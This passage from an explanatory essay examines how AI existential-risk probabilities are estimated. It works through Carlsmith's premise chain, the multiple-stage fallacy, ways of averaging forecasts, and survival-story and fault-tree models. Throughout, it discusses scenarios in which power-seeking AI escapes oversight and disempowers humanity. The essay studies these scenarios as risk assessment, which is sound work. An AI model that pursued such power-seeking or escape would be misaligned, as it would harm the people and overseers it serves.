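The $1 trillion threshold splits what could have been a single step into premises 4 and 5, which together have a probability of 0.65 × 0.40, or 26%. With a threshold of $10 trillion, premise 4 would be less likely and premise 5 more likely. A consistent forecaster might give them 40% and 65%, which again multiply to 26%. If the product changes when only the threshold changes, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

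### Granting the premises one at a time

Since each probability assumes all the earlier premises, we can grant the first few and multiply only those that remain. Carlsmith's chain then gives six different figures for the same catastrophe:

| Premises granted | What we suppose has happened | Probability that the whole chain comes true |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 5.1% |
| 1 | Building APS systems has become possible and affordable | 7.9% |
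| 1 and 2 | There are also strong incentives to build them | 9.9% |
| 1 to 3 | Safe ones have also proved much harder to build | 25% |
| 1 to 4 | Power-seeking systems have done over $1 trillion of damage | 38% |
| 1 to 5 | AI has permanently disempowered nearly everyone | 95% |

Each figure is correct only when stated with its premises. The 95% is hardly a forecast, since it is conditional on the disaster happening and leaves open only how bad it is. The 38% is the relevant figure for officials planning how to respond after a trillion-dollar failure. Of the first four premises, the third would raise the estimate most if true, from 9.9% to 25%.

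The table also helps us compare Carlsmith's estimate with others. His 5% isn't directly comparable to Beckstead's 15%, because Beckstead was assuming that somebody develops AGI. The most comparable figures in Carlsmith's chain are 7.9% and 9.9%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the time window, because Carlsmith requires the catastrophe to happen by 2070 and Beckstead doesn't.

Every figure in the table is a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because such a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. A laboratory might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive, someone might deploy one by accident, or a system that doesn't quite qualify as APS might seek power anyway. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his 5% to account for these possibilities. He doesn't count catastrophes in which people misuse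 an obedient AI or in which AI goes wrong without seeking power.

### The 2022 revision

Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022 but didn't give new probabilities for the premises, so we can only work out what might have changed.

Faster AI progress than he had expected would hardly explain the revision on its own, unless it had made him practically certain that APS systems were coming. Raising the first premise from 65% to 100% and leaving the others unchanged brings the chain only to 7.9%, or about 10% with his allowance for other routes. Earlier arrival might also have changed the later premises, since developers would have less time to learn how to control the systems and there would be more years before 2070 in which things could go wrong.

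Small changes spread along the chain would be enough. In an invented example, if he raised the first five premises to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, the total would double to 10.4%, even though no premise had moved by more than 12 percentage points.

Quoting "more than 10%" as Carlsmith's view in 2026 would be a mistake, because the figure is over four years old and his work has changed. He left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude, as he explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. Readers who want an up-to-date estimate can put their own numbers into his chain, as a group of superforecasters later did. Someone who is 95% sure of the first premise and accepts his 2021 figures for the rest gets 7.5%.

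### Rewording the chain

People may answer differently when a question comes in more pieces, or when it is about survival instead of disaster. As a check, Carlsmith restated his argument in other forms. The shortest has three steps. There is a 65% chance that APS systems become feasible, a 35% chance that safe ones are then much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and a 20% chance that the dangerous ones then disempower humanity on the scale of an existential catastrophe:

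0.65 × 0.35 × 0.20 ≈ 0.046

The second step falls from 40% in the longer chain to 35% here because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build APS systems. We can use the law of total probability to find his implied estimate, x, for when incentives are weak. Strong incentives have a probability of 80%, so 0.80 × 40% + 0.20 × x = 35%, which gives x = 15%. That fits his explanation that a dangerous system is less likely to look worth deploying when nobody has much reason to want it.

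The two totals are slightly inconsistent. Any future in which all six premises come true also satisfies the three steps, so the three-step chain should give a probability at least as high as the six-premise chain. Instead it gives 4.6%, while the six-premise chain gives 5.1%. Raising the last step from 20% to 23% would fix this. The discrepancy is just rounding, since he gives every probability to the nearest 5%, and he reports both totals as about 5%.

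The positive versions need different arithmetic. They give a 35% chance that APS systems won't be feasible, a 65% chance that, if they are, safe ones won't be much harder to build, and an 80% chance that, if they are harder, humanity still won't lose its power. Multiplying these would give 18%, which is a meaningless number. Catastrophe requires every step to go wrong, but a single step that goes right is enough to avoid it, so we add up the ways out:

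0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 ≈ 0.95

The positive version of the full chain also gives an estimate of about 95%. Carlsmith found the exercise somewhat helpful but doubted it removed much bias, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of his six premises.

### Ranges in place of single numbers

Carlsmith calls his probabilities unstable. When he put low and high estimates into all six premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever he had been thinking about. A range this wide doesn't require extreme inputs. To use invented figures, 50%, 65%, 25%, 45%, 30% and 90% multiply to 1%, while 85%, 95%, 70%, 85%, 85% and 98% multiply to 40%.

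*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund's contest, attempts to treat such ranges systematically. Its author searched two forums for models of AI risk with a probability for every step, and found only Carlsmith's model and ten reviews that put new numbers into it. The author then surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. For the survey questions, the author adapted Carlsmith's chain to the Future Fund's question by assuming that AGI is invented, setting no deadline for the catastrophe, and adding a step in which nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task. The results are therefore comparable with Beckstead's 15%, but not with Carlsmith's 5%.

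Multiplying the average answers to the six steps gave a risk of 18.7%, while the respondents' direct estimates of the total averaged 23.2%. But averages hide the spread of the answers, so the author borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to study why we see no sign of alien civilisations. For each step, a computer picks a respondent at random and takes their answer, then it multiplies the six answers. Repeating this 5,000 times produced a distribution of possible risks, more than half of which were below 3%. The essay's headline figure, the geometric mean of the distribution, was about 1.6%.

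Estimates built this way cluster at low values because a very low probability for one step reduces the total more than a high probability for another can raise it. Six steps of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them falls to 10%, the total drops to 0.8%, and raising another to 100%, the maximum, brings it back only to 1.3%.

### Which average to use

To find the geometric mean of two numbers, we multiply them and take the square root. With 5,000 numbers, we multiply them all and take the 5,000th root. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. The two can be very far apart when the numbers differ by large factors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is either 0.1% or 20%, depending on some fact we don't know, and that both are equally likely:

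arithmetic mean = (0.1% + 20%) / 2 = 10.05%
geometric mean = √(0.001 × 0.20) ≈ 1.4%

The main objection to the 1.6% is that a person's overall probability has to be the arithmetic mean. This follows from the law of total probability. Of 1,000 futures in the example, 500 have a risk of 0.1% and 500 have a risk of 20%. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.5 in the first group and 100 in the second, so the overall risk is 100.5 in 1,000. Someone who priced bets at the geometric mean would sell a bet that pays $1 on catastrophe for 1.4 cents, while expecting to pay out 10 cents.

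The geometric means in the example also don't add up to 100%. The chances of avoiding catastrophe are 99.9% and 80%, with a geometric mean of 89.4%. Adding the 1.4% for catastrophe gives less than 91%. The essay avoids this problem by taking the geometric mean of the odds and converting the result back to a probability. A probability of 20%, for instance, is odds of 0.20 to 0.80, or 0.25. This method gives 1.6% for catastrophe and 98.4% for its absence, which add up to 100%, but 1.6% is still far below the 10% that the person ought to believe.

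The simulation's results show the same problem. In about 5% of the simulated worlds, the risk was 50% or more. Those worlds alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, which is more than 1.6%. The arithmetic mean of the whole distribution was about 9.7%.

Geometric means also depend heavily on the lowest answers. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* counts every answer of 0% as 1% and every answer of 100% as 99%, because the odds can't be averaged otherwise. When the author later dropped the highest and lowest tenths of the answers to each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

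The geometric mean of odds is easier to justify when several people have forecast the same event from much the same evidence and we want one number from the group. It has outperformed the arithmetic mean in some large tests of pooled forecasts. The survey consists of people's forecasts, so the author had some reason to choose the geometric mean. But the essay presents the spread as a range of worlds we might be living in, and averaging over possible worlds requires the arithmetic mean.

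The author thought that the whole distribution mattered more than either average, and urged funders to spend more on finding out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. The survey doesn't support that advice, because each respondent gave a single number for each step, which doesn't show how much there is to find out. Someone who thinks pure luck will decide whether we survive would answer 50%. So would someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, depending on how hard AI is to control. The second person could learn a great deal from research that would tell the first nothing, and the survey can't distinguish them.

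### When the steps rise and fall together

Anyone who puts ranges into a chain would like to average each step and multiply the averages. This gives the correct arithmetic mean if the steps are independent, so that learning the true value for one would tell us nothing about the others. For two uncertain inputs X and Y, the general rule is:

mean of (X × Y) = mean of X × mean of Y + covariance of X and Y

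The covariance is positive if the two tend to be high together, negative if one tends to be high when the other is low, and zero if they are independent. In this invented example, each of two steps has a probability of either 10% or 90%, and both values are equally likely:

| How the steps vary | Possible products | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 1%, 9%, 9%, 81% | 25% | 9% |
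| Together | 1%, 81% | 41% | 9% |
| In opposite directions | 9%, 9% | 9% | 9% |

Each step averages 50%, and multiplying those averages gives 25%, which is correct only in the first row. The geometric mean is the same in every row, so it can't be used to tell whether the steps are connected.

In a chain about AI they probably are. If it turns out to be very hard to control what an AI wants, then dangerous systems are more likely to be the easy ones to build, more likely to do serious damage and harder to correct afterwards. People's answers are connected as well, because someone who is optimistic about one step is often optimistic about the next. The simulation in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* broke that connection by mixing one person's answer to the first step with another's to the second. When the author instead multiplied each respondent's own six answers, the arithmetic mean was 17.3%. The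 same 42 people can therefore seem to believe very different things:

| How the answers are combined | Risk of catastrophe given AGI |
|---|---|
| Average of people's direct estimates of the total | 23.2% |
| Average for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the arithmetic mean | 17.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, multiply, then take the arithmetic mean | 9.7% |
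| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean | 2.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, multiply, then take the geometric mean | 1.6% |

The averages in the first two rows are geometric means of odds. Mixing the answers cut the arithmetic mean by almost half, but the choice between the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds makes an even bigger difference.

A forecaster who gives single numbers can account for the connection between steps without calculating any covariance, provided that each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. In the second row of the two-step example, both steps have a 10% chance or both have a 90% chance, and the first step has a 50% chance overall. If the first step happens, the probability that we are in the world where both steps have a 90% chance rises from 50% to 90%. The second step then has a probability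 of 0.90 × 90% plus 0.10 × 10%, or 82%, and 0.50 × 0.82 gives the correct 41%. Using 50% for the second step would ignore the evidence from the first.

To account for what the steps have in common, the computer can first draw a value for how hard it is to control AI, instead of drawing the six probabilities separately from their ranges. It then chooses a probability for each step that fits that value, multiplies the probabilities, and repeats the process. Carlsmith also tried drawing the probabilities of his premises from ranges. The results had a narrower spread than his 1% to 40%, but he warned that this method missed some of the correlations between the premises.

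## Testing a chain for errors

A chain can look careful and still give a figure that is far too low. In the best-known example, from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, and six halves multiply to about 2%.

By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of Silver's six stages. Silver's numbers for the last two implied a 25% chance of winning, while prediction markets put it at about 75%, and Trump went on to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used this as an example of what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, the alleged error of reaching a falsely low probability by splitting an event into many steps. He pointed out that anyone can do this to almost any event, including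 ones that later happen, and advised people to abandon the method altogether.

Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was a bad forecast, because things with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty. The doubtful part is the 25% chance of getting through the last two stages after passing the first four. If Silver had made it 75%, his original total would have been 0.0625 × 0.75, or 4.7%, which is three times as high but still low. Traders in the March markets also knew how large Trump's wins were and which rivals had dropped out. A forecaster in August had to average over every way of passing four stages, including narrow ones, so the gap between 25% and 75% probably overstates Silver's error.

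*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (Jeff Kaufman, 2016) quotes Yudkowsky's list of three errors: people don't update enough on the earlier steps, overlook other routes to the same outcome, and avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%. A chain can contain any one of these without the others, so it is best to check for each separately.

### Updating on the earlier steps

In this invented example, a catastrophe needs five steps. In a hard world each step has a 90% chance, in an easy world each has a 10% chance, and the two worlds are equally likely. Taken separately, each step has an average chance of 50%, and five of those multiply to about 3%. But the true probability is almost ten times as high:

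0.50 × 0.90⁵ + 0.50 × 0.10⁵ ≈ 0.295

As in the earlier two-step example, the 3% ignores what each step tells us about the next. The table shows what a forecaster who updated correctly would believe:

| Step | Probability of the hard world before this step | Probability of this step, given the earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 89.0% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 89.9% |
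| 5 | 99.98% | 90.0% |

The numbers in the last column multiply to 29.5%. A forecaster who updates only partway still gets a poor answer. For instance, raising each of the last four steps from 50% to 65% brings the total to only 9%.

Yudkowsky suspects that even people who know they should update still update too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than living through one. Kaufman agrees that this is a weakness of chains and a reason to take their results less seriously.

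One remedy is to make the common cause a premise of its own. Carlsmith suggests this in his replies to *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a review of his report by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares. If Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, Carlsmith says, the forecaster should ask how likely that was. In an invented example, there is a 10% chance that he was, and his chance of passing each stage is 85% if he was and 45% if he wasn't. His chance of passing the first stage is then 49%, almost the same as Silver's figure, but his chance of winning the nomination is 4.5% instead of 1.6%. After he has passed four stages, it is 51% instead of 25%.

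The common cause is harder to identify in a chain about AI. Carlsmith's candidates include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and a civilisation that is generally incompetent in its response. But he doesn't see why the difficulty of controlling AI should be connected to when it arrives or how well people respond. He thinks the better candidate is a fact about the forecasters, namely that Yudkowsky may be right about AI in general. If several of Yudkowsky's predictions came true, we should trust the rest more.

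An earlier step can also make a later one less likely. In Carlsmith's chain, AI systems first do more than $1 trillion of damage and then disempower nearly everyone. He expects the damage to alarm people. He can imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres if an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it. Soares expects almost no response. He describes the coronavirus pandemic as a $10 trillion warning about biological risks and predicts that governments still won't ban the research that makes viruses more dangerous. He also thinks such warnings from AI would be rare, because few systems could do a trillion dollars of damage but couldn't kill everyone. Carlsmith had some sympathy with that last point and was considering changing his fifth premise because of it.

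They disagree here about what would follow from a trillion-dollar disaster, but both update on it. A low probability late in a chain is therefore not enough to show that its author forgot to update, and we have to ask why it is low.

### Do reviewers' answers reveal the error?

Carlsmith published his reviewers' probabilities alongside his own, and one forum post cites them as evidence that forecasters underestimate how closely the steps are connected. Its author found that reviewers who gave a high probability to one premise tended to give high probabilities to the others, but admits that the statistical test can hardly be trusted with so few reviewers.

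Four reviewers gave the third premise, that safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, a probability of at least 70%. They averaged 82% for the fifth premise, the disempowerment of nearly everyone. The six other reviewers who gave a number for both premises averaged 38% for the fifth.

This doesn't show that any of them failed to update. An optimist who is certain that we live in the easy world might give 10% to every step, and a pessimist who is certain that we live in the hard one might give 90%. Their answers would be perfectly correlated, yet each chain would be right given what its author believes. Conversely, a hundred people who are all unsure which world they live in might all give 50% to every step. They would all be making the error, but their answers would show no correlation because they don't vary.

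The reviewers' answers do matter to a reader who can't tell which of them is right. A reader who thinks the optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right is in the same position as the forecaster in the five-step example, and should estimate 30% rather than 3%.

They can also matter to a reviewer who disagrees strongly with the others. The most sceptical reviewer gave 0.1% to Carlsmith's third premise and 0.5% to his fifth. The most worried of those who answered every step gave 75% and 95%. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the sceptic gives the worried reviewer's view one chance in 1,000 of being right. That small chance accounts for three-quarters of the sceptic's 0.1%, because 0.001 × 75% is 0.075%. If the third premise came true, the sceptic should therefore think that the worried reviewer is right with a probability of 75%. Leaving the other premises aside, the fifth premise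 then has this probability:

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.005 ≈ 0.71

So the sceptic's 0.5% may be much too low even on the sceptic's own beliefs. But even a very large failure to update in one step can make no practical difference to the conclusion. Here, correcting the 0.5% raises the total only from 0.00002% to about 0.003%, because the third premise is still so unlikely.

### Avoiding high probabilities

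Forecasters who want to look reasonably uncertain about every step will give each one a probability near 50%. Soares points out that the overall probability then depends mainly on the number of steps. With *n* steps it is about 1 in 2ⁿ, so three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these, and Soares worries that the number of steps produced it.

If Carlsmith had been filling in answers near 50% for each step, his three-step total should have been about eight times his six-step total. Instead, the three-step total was 4.6% and the six-step total was 5.1%. This is only weak evidence against the charge, because he wrote the short version after the long one and already knew what answer he expected.

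Soares tried the same test on himself. For Carlsmith's three steps he gave 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six steps he gave 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to about 69%. He took the drop as a sign that the number of steps had affected him too. But the three-step chain should give a somewhat higher total because it includes some catastrophes that the six-step chain leaves out, so the eight-point gap could be partly due to this difference and partly due to bias.

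Rounding down the probabilities of near-certain steps causes the largest errors in long chains. Ten steps with a 98% chance each multiply to 82%, but someone who thinks 98% sounds overconfident and writes 90% each time gets 35%. People who have read about overconfidence may be especially likely to do this, since they have learned that events people call 90% certain often happen less than 90% of the time. The remedy is to ask how each step could fail, given that all the earlier steps have happened. If nobody can describe a plausible failure, the step should have a probability close to 100%, or it shouldn't be a separate step.

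### Experiments on splitting events up

Psychologists have found that people also make mistakes when they judge a long story as a whole. In an experiment Maya Bar-Hillel reported in 1973, people chose between bets on drawing red marbles from bags. One bet was on drawing red once from a bag in which half the marbles were red. Another was on drawing red seven times in a row, replacing the marble each time, from a bag in which 90% were red. Most people preferred the seven draws, although the chance of winning was only 48% (0.9⁷). Most also preferred the single draw to a bet with a 52% chance of winning, which was on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10% were red.

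These people overestimated the chance that everything on a list would happen and underestimated the chance that at least one thing would. This favours chains, because if a person's direct estimate of a many-step catastrophe is too high for the same reason, multiplying the steps will correct it. But the experimenter told people the 90%, and the draws were independent, whereas a forecaster has to estimate the probability of each step and work out how the steps affect one another.

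Splitting can distort judgement too, when the parts are alternative ways for something to happen. In a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked laypeople and car mechanics why a car might fail to start. The average probability given to causes other than the battery, fuel system or engine was 22% when the researchers grouped those causes together, and 44% when they listed some of them separately, such as the starting and ignition systems. The mechanics surely knew about ignition systems, but gave them too little weight when nobody mentioned them.

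Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general theory of this effect in 1994. In one of their studies, students put the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause at 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, with averages of 22%, 18% and 33%, a total of 73%.

Listing many ways for AI to cause a catastrophe will therefore tend to raise a forecaster's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and listing many ways to survive will tend to lower it. The car study also supports Yudkowsky's complaint about overlooked routes, since people gave too little probability to causes that weren't on the list. No one in these three experiments had to imagine that several surprising steps had already happened, so the results don't settle whether forecasters update enough.

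### In defence of chains

The multiplication rule is a theorem, so if every probability in a chain is correct given the earlier steps, the product is correct too, however many steps there are. Errors come from assigning incorrect probabilities to the steps, or from treating the probability of one route to an outcome as the total probability of that outcome.

Yudkowsky's other example of the fallacy was Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that someone can revive them later. Kaufman replies that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones and had said so in a footnote. His figure for the cryonics company going out of business, for example, was the chance that it would fail given that society hadn't collapsed. He had also tried to update on what success at the earlier steps would imply. He thought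 it unlikely that running a simulation of his brain would be too expensive, because a civilisation that could scan a frozen brain would probably have very cheap computers.

He accepts part of the criticism. In his first version, the steps for "other" reasons gave a combined 75% chance of failure, which he later corrected. But he denies that he listed extra steps to get a low answer. He wanted cryonics to work, had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up, and would have signed up if his estimate had reached it. He could think of only one serious alternative route, physical revival of the frozen body, and he gave it less than a 0.1% chance.

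Kaufman argues more generally that businesses use chains all the time. To predict how many visitors to its website will buy something, a company estimates what share of them will get past each step on the way to a purchase. He says that these estimates do fairly well, and much better than guessing the final share directly. This is good evidence for the arithmetic but weaker evidence for chains about AI. A company can count the people who reach each page and how many of them continue, so it can measure the conditional probability instead of having to imagine the condition. Forecasters have no such data on how often civilisations that build dangerous AI lose control of it.

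Carlsmith defends splitting an argument into steps because merging them can hide how much has to go wrong. In his replies to Soares he gives an extreme example, the prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. It would be a mistake to refuse to split this up. Updating still matters, because if you did win the lottery just before New Year, you should start to suspect that whoever made the prediction knows something. Carlsmith thinks an author has to judge how many separate things an argument requires. For AI he doesn't see how there could be fewer than two, since somebody has to build the AI and people then have to fail to survive it, and he regards three steps as close to the minimum.

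Soares accepts that some arguments really do have many steps. His complaint is about which side of the question Carlsmith split up.

### Splitting survival instead of catastrophe

As a check for bias, Carlsmith had restated his chain in terms of what could go right, and got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares doesn't accept this as an answer to the multiple-stage fallacy, because in this version any single success is enough for survival. Someone who answers 50% at each of six points will put the chance of survival at 63 in 64, which is the same bias as before. He suggests trying an argument in which survival needs several things to go right together. Humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take the problem seriously and are competent to solve it. Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%:

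0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.225

The chance of survival is now 22.5%, so the chance of catastrophe is 77.5%. Soares made up these numbers to illustrate this kind of argument. His own estimate of 77% comes from his answers to Carlsmith's three steps, and its similarity to 77.5% is a coincidence.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but pointed out that the result depends on whether survival requires all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a less competent group of researchers might solve an easy problem. If humanity has a 50% chance of survival (an invented figure) when any of the three is missing, and is sure to survive when it has them all, its overall chance is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.50, or 61%. The argument therefore needs an estimate of survival when any of the three is missing, just as a conditional estimate needs the remaining branch.

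A more developed version of the approach comes from three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*. They describe four ways for humanity to survive AI. Science might prove too difficult for anyone to build extremely powerful systems (a "technical plateau"), or humanity might ban the research (a "cultural plateau"). If such systems do exist, their goals might keep them from destroying us ("alignment"), or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones ("oversight"). One success is enough, so catastrophe requires all four to fail:

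P(catastrophe) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(ban fails | no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails | neither plateau) × P(oversight fails | none of the others works)

The conditions matter here too. Cappelen and colleagues compare the situation to being stranded on an island that two companies might send a boat to. You need to know how likely the second company is to send a boat when the first one doesn't.

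They work through the totals for several imaginary people. Each row gives the chance that a safeguard succeeds if the ones before it have failed:

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
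| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

Four safeguards that each fail 90% of the time leave a 66% risk, and four that each fail half the time leave a 6% risk. The paper also reports a risk of about 24% to 81% for someone who gives each safeguard a 5% to 25% chance of success. The lower figure should be 32%, the product of four 75% failure rates.

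Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, at least about 5%. Suppose you think there is at most an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus saves us. For your estimate of the total risk to be below 5%, you must also think that alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working if both plateaus fail. They don't think anyone who has seen the difficulties with each safeguard can be that confident in all of them.

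This total isn't comparable with Carlsmith's 5%, which only covers the period to 2070. Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years, and they count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. They argue that oversight looks much weaker over such a long period because small risks accumulate. A hypothetical safeguard with a 0.1% chance of failing each year would have a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand years. Applying their low estimate for oversight to the next fifty years would therefore greatly overstate the risk.

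### How listing safeguards can inflate the risk

The main objection to this approach is that a list of safeguards is probably incomplete. In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues discuss the philosopher Leonard Dung's argument that many superhuman AI systems might exist at once and that the well-behaved ones might restrain the others. This differs from "oversight", in which people do the restraining. There may also be ways to survive that nobody has thought of. Dung concludes that the method gives an upper limit on the risk, while a chain of steps towards catastrophe gives a lower limit.

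Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that the overestimate is large. They compare the method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels. He could stay away for some other reason, but that would be odd, because we know a good deal about why people miss parties. That knowledge comes from experience, which we lack for civilisations surviving superhuman AI, so the comparison is weaker than it looks.

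We can at least calculate how much a missing safeguard would matter. A safeguard that works 20% of the time when the other four have failed cuts every total by a fifth. The pessimist's 66% becomes 52%, and the moderate optimist's 6.25% becomes 5%. To bring the pessimist's total below 5%, the missing safeguards would have to work more than 92% of the time.

The safeguards can also fail together, and ignoring this understates the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the four safeguards fails 90% of the time in a hard world and 10% of the time in an easy one, and that the two worlds are equally likely. Each safeguard then fails 50% of the time on average, and multiplying the four averages gives 6.25%, but the true risk is about 33%. An estimate based on a list of safeguards can therefore be too high because the list omits one, or too low because its author treats them as independent.

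Cappelen and colleagues say their method has the advantage of making sceptics explain how humanity will survive, instead of merely criticising stories about how it will be destroyed. Shifting the burden of proof this way is a problem because people tend to doubt any specific story about the future. Someone who finds all four survival stories speculative and gives each of them 10% will get a 66% risk. The same person might find every step towards catastrophe speculative, give each of Carlsmith's six steps 30%, and get less than 0.1%. If both estimates cover the same outcome and period, they can't both be what the person believes. The person will learn more from working out which answers have to change than from either total.

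### Adding the routes that bypass the chain

A chain towards catastrophe leaves out every catastrophe that skips one of its steps. If we know what share of catastrophes go through the chain, we can correct for this by dividing:

P(catastrophe) = P(all steps happen) / P(all steps happen | catastrophe)

When the last step of a chain is the catastrophe itself, as in Carlsmith's, dividing the chain's probability by the share of catastrophes that would satisfy its premises gives the total probability of catastrophe. If half of all catastrophes from power-seeking AI would satisfy his six premises, his 5.1% becomes about 10%. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith says he doesn't think the catastrophes that don't satisfy his premises make up anything close to half. He thinks almost any catastrophe from power-seeking AI would involve AI that can plan and would do a great deal of damage, as his premises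 require.

It is usually easier to add the missing routes one by one. For each step, we suppose that the earlier steps happened and this one didn't, and ask how a catastrophe could still follow. In the table, the 5% chance that a dangerous system does over $1 trillion of damage when safe ones are easy to build is invented, and so is the 30% chance that it does so when incentives are weak. The other numbers are Carlsmith's, including the 15% that follows from his three-step version:

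| Route | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All six premises are true | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 | 5.1% |
| Incentives are strong and safe systems are easy enough to build, but someone deploys a dangerous one | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.95 | 0.6% |
| Incentives are weak, but someone deploys a dangerous system | 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.95 | 0.2% |

The three rows add up to about 6%, which fits Carlsmith's guess that other routes would add a percentage point or two. We can add them because no future belongs to more than one row.

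Fault trees are a way to draw such calculations. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) puts the catastrophe at the top and works downwards, joining events with AND and OR. The top AND joins two events: an AI gains a decisive advantage over humanity, and it then acts unsafely. Each event requires three conditions. For the AI to gain the advantage, it must be possible for an AI to become superintelligent by improving itself, someone must build one that can do so, and the measures to contain it must fail. For it to act unsafely, people must fail to give it safe goals, it must not develop safe goals of its own, and nothing must deter it.

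Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, because they think most of them are too uncertain to estimate without a lot more research. But the structure of their tree already shows where its users could go wrong. Six conditions joined by AND form a chain, and a person who gave each condition 50% would get 1.6% for the whole chain. The tree also covers only AI that becomes superintelligent by improving itself. To include AI that becomes dangerous in some other way, we would have to add a second tree and join the two with an OR.

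To calculate an AND, we multiply conditional probabilities. For an OR, we add the probabilities and subtract the overlap, so that we don't count futures with both events twice:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

If several routes are independent of one another, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, there is a shorter way. We multiply the chances of avoiding each one and subtract the result from 1:

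P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ)

Dependence between events usually affects the probability that at least one happens (an OR) less than the probability that all of them happen (an AND). If two routes to catastrophe each have a 10% chance, the probability that at least one occurs is 19% if they are independent, 20% if they never occur together and 10% if they always do. If two required steps each have a 50% chance, the probability that both occur can be anything from 0% to 50%.

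For the routes under the OR, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates AI that escapes human control from harmful use by people, failures inside organisations, and competition that pushes developers into unsafe decisions. It argues that blocking one route isn't enough to establish that the overall risk is low, because we also have to examine the other routes and any weaknesses they share. In one route, people hand more and more decisions to AI, gradually lose their influence over the future, and eventually have no realistic way of getting it back, all without a sudden disaster. This could happen without the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. It also need not involve an AI that seeks power, and if it doesn't, it falls outside the risk he was estimating but still belongs in a total for AI.

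Adding routes can also make the estimate too high. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each give a total of about 10%. A forecaster who is unwilling to go as low as 1% and gives each route 5% instead gets about 40%. This is the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse, and it is easy to miss when someone says there are many ways for things to go wrong but gives no numbers.

### A checklist

1. Estimate the steps in order. Before each one, write a short news report in which all the earlier steps have happened, then ask what else you would now believe.
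2. Look for a fact that would make several steps more likely together, such as AI being hard to control. Give that fact its own probability, and calculate the chain once with it and once without it.
3. For every step below 95%, describe how it could fail after the earlier steps have happened. If you can't, raise the number.
4. Merge two neighbouring steps and estimate them as one. If the answer differs from their product, find out why before choosing between them.
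5. At each step, ask how the catastrophe could happen without it, and add that route to the total.
6. Estimate the chance of survival from its own list of requirements or safeguards, for the same outcome and window. If it doesn't add up to about 100% with your estimate of catastrophe, change the answers you trust least.

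## Asking forecasters for conditional estimates

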